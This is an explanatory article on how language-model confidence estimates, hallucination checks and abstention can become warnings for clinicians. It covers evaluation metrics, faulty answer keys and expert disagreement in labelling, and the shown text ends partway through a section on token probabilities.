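# Turning language-model uncertainty into warnings that clinicians can use

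## What a warning about a model's answer has to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. Its familiar forms follow fixed rules. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a notice appears on the screen. Any such automatic notice in an electronic record system is an alert, and an interruptive alert is one that the doctor must dismiss or answer before continuing. In the past few years, clinicians have also begun using language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. A language model composes each answer afresh rather than following rules that somebody wrote in advance, and some of its answers are wrong in ways that nobody anticipated.

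Much of physicians' use of AI is for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents used AI for at least one task in their practice. (The widely quoted 81% adds physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.) Some 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts and 17% for help with diagnosis. The next clinician will read a draft note and act on it, even though the note gives no advice and so is not decision support in the strict sense.

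Direct questions about treatment are common too. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes research on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a plausible mistake unaided. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that use has surged this year while physicians worry about accuracy.

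### Signals, and whose error they concern

A signal is the software's measure of how likely an output is to be wrong, computed before anyone sees the output. A warning is what the software shows the clinician based on that signal. Developers can use three main kinds of signal.

A confidence estimate is a number attached to an answer. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that suggests pneumonia. That suggestion means something very different to a doctor at a probability of 20% than at 90%. Older medical classifiers routinely produce such a number. Language models generate text piece by piece, and *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that this text may sound confident even when the underlying probabilities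 are very uncertain. Developers therefore need a further method to obtain the number.

A hallucination check looks for statements that are false or that the model's source does not support. Suppose a model drafts a discharge summary that lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among the medications the patient is going home on, but warfarin appears nowhere in the patient's record. A check that compares each statement in the draft with the record would flag that line, whether or not warfarin would have been a good choice. But it would miss an error that the draft repeated from the record.

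Abstention means that the model declines to answer or asks for more information. For example, if a clinician asks for the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear but gives no figure for the patient's kidney function, a model that abstains asks for the figure. DeBonis notes in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* that language models do not do this by default, though interventions help. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes one such intervention, a framework called BODHI by Maximin Lange and colleagues. It raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%, but Lange's team tested it only on vignettes (short written cases). Abstention also lowers coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and a model that always asked for more information would be useless even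 though it made no errors.

All of these signals concern the model's own output, but language models can also produce warnings about the clinician's work. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a model in this role across 16 specialties. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one as an aid to pharmacists who check prescriptions. AI Consult, a tool for primary care clinics in Nairobi, also warns clinicians about their own work.

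People use "AI warning" both for an alert about a doctor's prescription and for a warning about a model's answer, so it is easy to apply evidence about one to the other without noticing. The first is meant to make the doctor reconsider a judgement she has already made, while the second is meant to make her doubt the model, perhaps before she has formed any judgement of her own. Most of what researchers know about overrides (dismissing an alert without doing what it advises) and alert fatigue (declining attention among people who receive many alerts, most of little use) comes from rule-based alerts about clinicians' orders. This research is probably relevant to warnings about models, but its figures may not apply to them. The two kinds of warning can also combine. When a model flags a prescription, the flag itself may be wrong, and a confidence estimate can help determine whether a pharmacist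 should see it.

### One hundred answers

A made-up example illustrates the basic measures. A model gives 100 answers, and each has a reference label, right or wrong, from experts or an answer key. Eighty-five are right. The model assigns 95% confidence to 80 of its answers and 45% to the other 20, and the software puts a warning on those 20.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
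| Warning (confidence 45%) | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| No warning (confidence 95%) | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The 9 warnings on right answers are false alarms, and the 4 wrong answers without a warning are missed errors. Sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, is 11 of 15, or 73%. Specificity, the share of right answers that carry no warning, is 76 of 85, or 89%. Positive predictive value, the share of warnings that point to a real error, is 11 of 20, or 55%. Positive predictive value is the figure a clinician experiences directly, because it determines how often stopping to check a warning reveals an error.

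Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 76 of the 80 answers at 95% confidence were right, as were 9 of the 20 at 45%. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks wrong answers as less certain than right ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The table yields 1,275 pairs and an AUROC of 0.81. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.5.

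Now suppose the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 85%. Its calibration would still be perfect, because 85 of the answers are right. But every pair would be tied, so the AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would make the software warn about all 100 answers or none. Because the 85% describes only the model's overall accuracy, a clinician with time to check 20 answers would have to pick them at random and would find 3 of the 15 errors on average, compared with 11 using the signal in the table.

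Something close to this has happened with real patients' data. Gao and colleagues gave two models the records of 660 hospital patients and derived a probability of sepsis, arrhythmia or heart failure from the weight each model placed on "yes" and "no". The probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. For sepsis, the average gap between probability and observed frequency was 0.07, no worse than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records. Yet the signal's mean AUROC was 0.499, which is no better than chance. These were small or mid-sized models from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a signal can have a respectable calibration score without distinguishing patients who have a condition from those who don't.

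A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. If the model in the table had reported 99% and 90% confidence instead of 95% and 45%, the ranking and the warnings would be unchanged, but a doctor who read "90%" beside an answer from a group with 45% accuracy would be badly misled. A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison on medical questions, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.

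A system can also catch more cases simply by warning more often. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply that can follow a bleed around the brain. The model less often gave a "low risk" label to patients who went on to develop the complication, but its discrimination was no better than the specialists'. It used the label sparingly for all patients, including those who stayed well. Whether that is preferable depends on how harmful missed cases are compared with false alarms.

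### From an error to a better decision

When the model makes an error, even a signal with excellent scores helps the patient only if it detects the error, the clinician sees the warning and checks the answer, and her decision improves. If any step fails, the patient is no better off than without the warning, and the losses compound from step to step. In the example, the signal detects 11 of 15 errors. If, purely for illustration, clinicians notice 80% of warnings, check half of those they notice, and correct three-quarters of the errors they check, about 3 of the 15 errors would be corrected (11 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). A perfect signal would raise that to 4.5. Keeping the imperfect signal but persuading clinicians to check every warning they notice would raise it to 6.6.

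Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that disagreeing with a fluent, reasonable-sounding recommendation takes considerable mental effort, "especially in a busy shift", and that the system should therefore be responsible for making uncertainty visible. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, point to the same difficulty. A clinician who sees the uncertainty still needs something to check the answer against, and what she needs depends on the task. She can check the warfarin line in the discharge summary against the medication list, but for a doubtful diagnosis she may need another test or a specialist's opinion.

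The same steps apply to false alarms. If the clinician takes one of the 9 in the table seriously, she loses some time and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How often current systems are wrong

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), described the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The system, or a physician, has to ask for everything else. A separate language model holds the full case and releases findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case lacks, this model invents a consistent result. Within MAI-DxO,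 a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. Another model then grades that diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or higher counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's management would stay largely the same.

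MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. In a different study, an older model, OpenAI's o1, was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

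These scores are impressive, but they still leave about 52 of the 304 hard cases and one in five of the ordinary ones with a wrong diagnosis. The cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the tool on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

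If the panel gives a diagnosis only when it is certain enough, many of its wrong diagnoses presumably come from cases where its certainty was already high, so certainty alone may be a poor guide to them. The study's scores also suggest that a physician who gets a warning on a hard case is less likely than the system to reach the right diagnosis unaided. Judging a proposed diagnosis may well be easier than finding one, and a physician can respond to a warning by ordering another test instead of overruling the system, but the scores do not show how much either would help. A good list of alternative diagnoses would be useful at that point. However, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, models in another 2026 study were consistently worse at producing such a list than at naming the final diagnosis, although the researchers had switched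 off the models' web search and reasoning.

In most respects, useful warnings become harder to produce as models improve. When errors become rarer and the uncertainty signal stays the same, a larger share of warnings are false alarms, and clinicians who keep finding nothing wrong have good reason to stop checking. The remaining errors may also be the ones that most resemble right answers, if developers have already removed the obvious ones.

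Rarer errors also make the warning system harder to test. With 52 errors, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If the model were wrong 2% of the time, a hospital would need about 2,600 answers with reference labels to collect 52 errors. It could gather the answers by silent running, which means using the warning system on live cases and recording its output without showing it to clinicians. Experts would still have to label the answers, though nearly all of them would be right.

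## Deciding what counts as an error

A hospital that runs a warning system silently cannot score the warnings until somebody decides which of the model's answers were wrong. Developers face the same problem earlier, because they train many signals on reference labels and choose between signals by comparing them with those labels. Faulty labels can lead them to discard a good signal or build one that reproduces the labels' errors.

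The labels come from five main sources: exam answer keys, expert panels, rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) written by physicians, sentence-by-sentence comparison with a source document, and another language model. The same answer can be an error by one standard and acceptable by another.

### Examination answer keys

Exam questions are the easiest source of error labels. The test portion of MedQA, a widely used question set, has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each describes a patient and offers four options, and any choice other than the one in the answer key counts as an error. Anyone can score a model this way in seconds and get the same result. But the label does not distinguish a near miss from a lethal choice, and a model gets full credit for a correct answer that it reached by bad reasoning.

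The answer options also prevent errors that would occur in practice. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 questions from three examination-style sets, first with the options and then without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Clinicians' questions come without options, so a developer who tunes a signal on multiple-choice questions never sees many of the errors that the signal will have to detect. The drop probably overstates how many errors the options prevent, because some questions, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a molar, don't make sense without them.

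Some keys are simply wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a question whose key names the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing, when the correct answer is the trigeminal nerve. Other questions lost something on their way into the dataset. A physician who reviewed samples from four question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) came across a MedQA question that depends on a missing electrocardiogram, and a dental question about blade angles whose four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D". A sensible model would reply that it cannot answer, and the key would count that reply as an error. (Researchers also make questions unanswerable on purpose, by deleting facts, to test whether a model abstains.)

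Estimates of how many items are faulty vary with the question set and who checks it. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, board-certified US primary care physicians relabelled the MedQA test set, looking for missing figures, wrong answer keys and questions with several defensible answers. Three resident physicians checked 100 items of *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a newer set built on the records of obstetric and gynaecological patients, and their audit led to an estimate that fewer than 5% of its answer keys are clearly wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports a much higher figure for MedCalc, which asks models to calculate clinical scores. An automated auditor reviewed each of the 1,047 test labels five times and found 279 of them (26.6%) suspicious in at least four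 reviews. Physicians adjudicated afterwards, so the 26.6% refers to suspected faults, not confirmed ones.

Faulty answer keys seem to be more common among the questions that models miss. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's full study, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. A newer model then reviewed the keys and judged 65 of those 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 of the 445 (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. One of the 107 questions asks whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday functioning, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke on its own. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". No clinician confirmed the newer model's verdicts, and models that learned from similar text may share a misconception. Still, at least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions, which is what one would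 expect if many of the keys were faulty.

Removing all 125 suspect questions left the ranking of the models unchanged. This is less reassuring for testing warnings than for choosing the best model, because the apparent errors are the items that a warning has to flag.

### A perfect signal and a faulty key

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and 5% of the answer key is faulty. Suppose also that a faulty item always causes a right answer to be marked wrong and leaves a wrong answer marked wrong. Then 45 of the 900 right answers are counted as errors along with the 100 real ones, for a total of 145. A perfect detector warns about the 100 real errors and nothing else, so its measured sensitivity is 100 of 145, or 69%.

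Now suppose the model improves until only 20 answers are wrong. The faulty items add 49 apparent errors, for a total of 69, so the same perfect detector scores only 29% (20 of 69).

| | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 45 | 49 |
| Errors recorded | 145 | 69 |
| Measured sensitivity of a perfect detector | 69% | 29% |
| Measured AUROC of a perfect detector | 0.84 | 0.64 |

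A developer who saw the 29% might conclude that the detector misses most errors and lower its threshold, which would produce false alarms while trying to catch errors that do not exist. Training on the faulty key could be worse. A signal trained to reproduce the key exactly would score 100% sensitivity in the right-hand column, but only 20 of its 69 warnings would point to a real error. The faulty key also distorts measured calibration, though less. The first model is right 90% of the time but scores 85.5% against the key, so it would look slightly overconfident even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

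Real faults are less tidy than these. If a model has memorised a wrong answer from the key, the test marks that answer as right and misses the error. This is a realistic possibility, since Nananukul and Kejriwal's strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options alone. Some of that may be inference, but some is probably memory.

Removing apparent errors takes fairly little work, because experts need to review only the recorded errors (145 in the first case) and not all 1,000 answers. Such a review can expose mistakes in the reference answers. When an emergency physician checked the automatic scoring in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, these mistakes accounted for 63% of the answers that the scorer had wrongly failed. Errors that an answer key or annotator has recorded as right are much harder to find, because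 they could be anywhere among the other 855 answers.

### Expert panels

When there is no answer key, or nobody trusts it, developers ask a panel of experts. An answer then counts as an error if the panel judges it wrong, usually by majority vote. This method misses any error that the whole panel overlooks, and it discards dissenting opinions.

That can discard a lot of opinion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists' concordance on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline cases. In another study it cites, pathologists who read the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

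Disagreement between experts and an answer key is also hard to interpret. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians who could not see the key assessed a model's answers to a set of MedQA questions on which it did badly. When they disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was difficult, the key was wrong, or the UK-trained clinicians were following different standards from the American ones behind the questions. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One of the two groups of clinicians agreed with the key 57.6% of the time on these questions, compared with 45.6% on the earlier ones. The evidence is modest, because the other group's agreement with the model hardly changed and the two batches contained different questions, but it suggests that experts who label answers for a test of warnings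 should not see the warnings first.

### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians listed criteria a good reply should meet and faults it should avoid, each weighted from −10 to +10 points. A model grades each reply against this list, and an error is either a criterion the reply doesn't meet or a listed fault it contains.

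Unlike an answer key, this method can give partial credit. But it misses any mistake that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, and points earned elsewhere can offset a dangerous omission. A developer who wants labels for a warning should therefore keep the verdict on each criterion as well as the total score.

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, covering 29,511 cases, most of which were judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A signal that perfectly reproduced one physician's verdicts would therefore still be counted wrong about a fifth of the time when tested against a colleague's.

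Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh graders were not responsible for most of the disagreement. Removing seven outlying physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

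Missing information was one of the few things that helped predict disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the information was adequate but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. This result is surprising and perhaps useful, since a hospital can give its labellers the full record. The likely gain is limited, though, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

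### Comparing each sentence with a source

Annotators can compare a draft note or summary with the source material the model was supposed to summarise. They count unsupported sentences as hallucinations and missing relevant information as omissions. Like an automated hallucination check, this comparison misses errors that the draft repeats from its source.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what was, to their knowledge, the largest manual evaluation of clinical notes written by a language model. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. They ran 18 experiments, changing the prompt or workflow between them. In each experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 consultation transcripts, mostly of mock primary care appointments.

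Fifty doctors annotated the notes and were paid £5 per note. Later recruits took a short online course and had to pass a questionnaire before taking part. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking all its sentences against the transcript and the transcript's sentences against the note. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences and their transcripts contained 49,590. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled any disagreements.

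The framework divides hallucinations into four classes:

| Class | What the model did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wrote something for which the transcript has no evidence | 82 |
| Negation | Contradicted a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixed up topics that were unrelated in the consultation | 33 |
| Causality | Guessed at the cause of a condition without support | 20 |

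It divides omissions by what is missing: details of the current problem, background (such as past illnesses, medications and allergies), or the doctor's explanation and plan. Any error is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' sentences (1.47%), of which 84 (44%) were major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the transcripts' sentences (3.45%), of which 286 (17%) were major. Hallucinations were much more likely to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. This matters for warnings because a check that marks hallucinated sentences in a note cannot mark sentences the note omits.

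The 1.47% rate sounds low partly because it is calculated per sentence. The average note had 29 sentences, and there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. The rate also combines results from good and bad prompts. One experiment, in which the model first had to extract a list of facts from the transcript, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The best two prompts did far better. In 25 notes, the first produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the second produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. In a separate comparison, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

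Asgari and colleagues then assessed the risk of the major errors, using a method adapted from the certification of medical devices. They rated each error's likelihood on five levels, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). They also rated its consequence on five levels, based on how bad the injury would be and whether it would affect one patient or several, and used a grid to combine the two ratings into a risk score. The score draws attention to rare errors that could kill, which a count of sentences would not do. But the ratings are coarse, since "medium" likelihood runs from 10% to 60%, and they are based on harms the reviewers thought possible rather than harms that happened.

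Few other studies have gone this far. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients. It also reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in counting may well explain part of that range. If each of Asgari and colleagues' 191 hallucinations had been in a different note, the same data would give a rate of 42% per note.

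### Errors that annotators miss, and labels from another model

All of these methods assume that a careful reader notices most errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested that assumption on 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first marked errors section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Where the readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers separately adjudicated the section, and the fact-checkers had to find published evidence.

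An individual first reader caught only about 20% of the errors in the adjudicated labels. GPT-5 caught 71% by the medical experts' labels and 80% by the fact-checkers', and about 90% of the sections it flagged contained an error. But when Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the labels on which all first readers agreed, its positive predictive value was 2%. The readers had unanimously marked just six sections as errors, so nearly everything GPT-5 found counted as a false alarm, and a developer with only the first readers' labels would have rejected a good detector.

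If annotators catch 20 of 100 real errors, a perfect detector that warns about all 100 appears to have a positive predictive value of 20%, because the other 80 warnings are counted as false alarms.

The contrast between 2% and 90% is probably somewhat exaggerated. The adjudicators saw GPT-5's comments, which may have swayed them, and its findings partly determined which sections they reviewed. New runs of the same model scored lower, though they still found far more errors than a single reader did. Some of the gap also arose because the adjudicators counted some missing information and bad citations, which the first readers' instructions had left out. Even so, the medical experts found a major error in 35% of their initial judgements on these disputed sections, so some of what the readers missed was serious.

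Readers do even worse when they judge a response as a whole. When every section of a one- or two-section response contained an error, readers most often rated the whole response fully accurate. A label for an entire response is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular sentence needs a warning.

GPT-5's results show the appeal of having another model supply the labels, but an error is then whatever that model recognises as one. In this study, GPT-5 missed between 20% and 29% of the errors that adjudicators confirmed. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used a model as a judge, but they gave it the answer key and asked only whether a free-text answer matched. A clinically trained veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the verdicts agreed with 49. Matching an answer to a key is much easier than finding a mistake unaided, so this agreement is weak evidence that a model can do the harder task. If the uncertainty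 signal also comes from the model that supplies the labels, or from a closely related one, both may make the same mistakes, which the test would count as successes.

### Adding severity to the label

Suppose one draft note leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and another says a three-day cough lasted four days. A right-or-wrong label treats these errors as equal. Asgari and colleagues counted 1,426 minor omissions and 286 major ones. With such a label, a check that found all the minor omissions and none of the major ones would have a sensitivity of 83% but would be useless for protecting patients.

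A warning takes the same amount of a clinician's time whether the error is grave or trivial, so the label should record how much harm the error could do. Developers can then report sensitivity separately for major errors, and hospitals can choose to warn on weaker suspicion when the potential harm is greater. Recording how obvious the error is would also help. A dose a thousand times too large is a severe error, but a pharmacist would probably notice it without a warning, whereas they could easily miss a dose twice too large. Asgari and colleagues define a major error by what would happen if nobody corrected it, so their definition doesn't cover how likely the error is to go uncorrected.

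### Keeping disagreement in the label

Experts often disagree about both correctness and severity, and the usual remedy is to take a vote. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth: a case study in dermatology*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) argue that treating the result as certain can make a system look better than it is. They distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable labelling and can be reduced with more or better annotators, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from limited information about the patient. If a photograph fits two skin conditions equally well, for example, showing it to more dermatologists will not remove the uncertainty. Instead of taking a vote, they use a statistical model to estimate from the annotations how plausible each diagnosis is.

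A simple version of this idea is to store the share of experts who call an answer wrong. If three of five physicians call it wrong, the stored label is 0.6, whereas a majority vote would record it as "wrong". Suppose one signal gives a 60% chance of error and another gives 100%. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Against the vote, the 60% signal scores 0.16 and the 100% signal scores 0. Averaged over the five physicians' separate verdicts, the 60% signal scores 0.24 and the 100% signal scores 0.40. The signal that reflects the physicians' disagreement therefore scores better when their verdicts are counted separately, but worse when they are reduced to a vote.

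Ranking metrics can also use such labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points to versions of the AUROC that accept probabilities in place of right and wrong. Even a definitive test does not always settle the label. The paper cites a melanoma study in which examining tissue under the microscope, the usual gold standard, reached an agreement of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

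Expressing uncertainty is sometimes the right answer. *AusClinBench* (2026) has 142 questions with answer keys that an Australian general practitioner wrote directly from current national policy and guidelines. In five of them, the guideline gives no directive, and the correct response is to say so. The benchmark scores these five separately and pairs each with a settled question on the same topic, which should reveal whether a model hedges on everything.

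The practical obstacle is that there are usually too few experts. With two, the stored share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had exactly two. Studies in live clinics, where physicians rate whole visits, are unlikely to have many more. A developer with a fixed budget might do best to have two experts label every answer, then send three others the answers on which the first two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that both missed.

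## Getting a confidence estimate from the model

Once a developer has reference labels, she can test signals against them. A confidence estimate is the most widely applicable signal, because it doesn't need a source document to check the answer against. There are four main ways to get one.

| Method | What the developer reads | Model calls per answer | Works on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A number or phrase that the model writes | 1 or 2 | Yes |
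| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of text in the answer | 1 | Only if the provider releases them |
| Sampling | Agreement among repeated answers | Usually 5 to 20 | Yes |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | 1 | Only for the provider |

Customers can use a closed model only through its provider's service, with no access to its inner workings. Most of the best-known commercial models are closed, so many hospitals can only ask the model how confident it is or sample several answers to the same question and compare them.

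Most medical tests of these methods used models from before 2025, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest. The newest tests cover GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in the second half of 2025. There seem to be no comparable results yet for models released in late 2026.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

The AUROC is the area under a curve. To draw the curve, a developer moves the warning threshold from one end of the scale to the other and, at each setting, plots the share of wrong answers that carry a warning against the share of right answers that do. The area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs, meaning pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence.

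Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin she takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then she averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated signal scores 0. Small test sets tend to inflate the error, because chance variation within a bin also produces a gap.

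The Brier score, averaged over all the answers, rewards both calibration and discrimination, which makes it convenient but sometimes hard to interpret. Consider three signals for the earlier example of 100 answers, 85 of them right:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for 80 answers, 45% for 20 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.81 |
| 99% for the same 80, 90% for the same 20 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.81 |
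| 85% for all 100 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.50 |

The overconfident signal in the second row can pick out errors, unlike the signal in the third row, but their Brier scores are almost identical and the third-row signal has the better ECE. A developer choosing a signal for warnings should therefore look at the AUROC first.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used a common two-step version. The model answers a question in response to the first prompt. The second prompt repeats the question and the answer, and the model rates its certainty from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). A developer could ask for a phrase such as "likely" instead, but would have to find out how often answers with that phrase are right before setting a threshold.

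The weakness of this method is that the number is just more generated text, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. In older models the connection was very weak. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, and no model had a gap of more than 6 points. Weaker models also tended to give higher confidence. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%.

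Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found much the same with nine models and 2,522 US licensing questions. The models typically gave confidence scores above 80, in multiples of five. GPT-3.5's typical score was 100, although it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

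Newer models look better calibrated. On 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, the average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged over six models, ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, though 100 questions per specialty is a small sample for estimating ECE.

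These scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, and its accuracy varied little between specialties (a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points). If it had written "91" after every answer, its average ECE would have been at most 0.043, which is better than it achieved. A low ECE on questions that a model nearly always gets right is poor evidence that its stated confidence can be used to identify its errors. The ultrasound study discussed below did test this, and found that the confidence stated in a single answer was clearly informative for only two of four models.

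### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, the developer can read off that letter's probability. This takes almost no extra computation, but only some providers release these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason. One workaround is to run a closed model's answer through an open model and read the open model's probabilities, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty.

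On exam questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, their AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 and was higher than that of stated confidence for all nine models. For GPT-4o, warning about every answer below the best threshold would have caught 87% of the errors, and 34% of the warnings would have been correct. With stated confidence, the figures would have been 74% and 21%. Both pairs of figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions. The best threshold for GPT-4o's token probability rounded to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 98% would have triggered a warning, though a clinician who saw the raw number would probably have been reassured.

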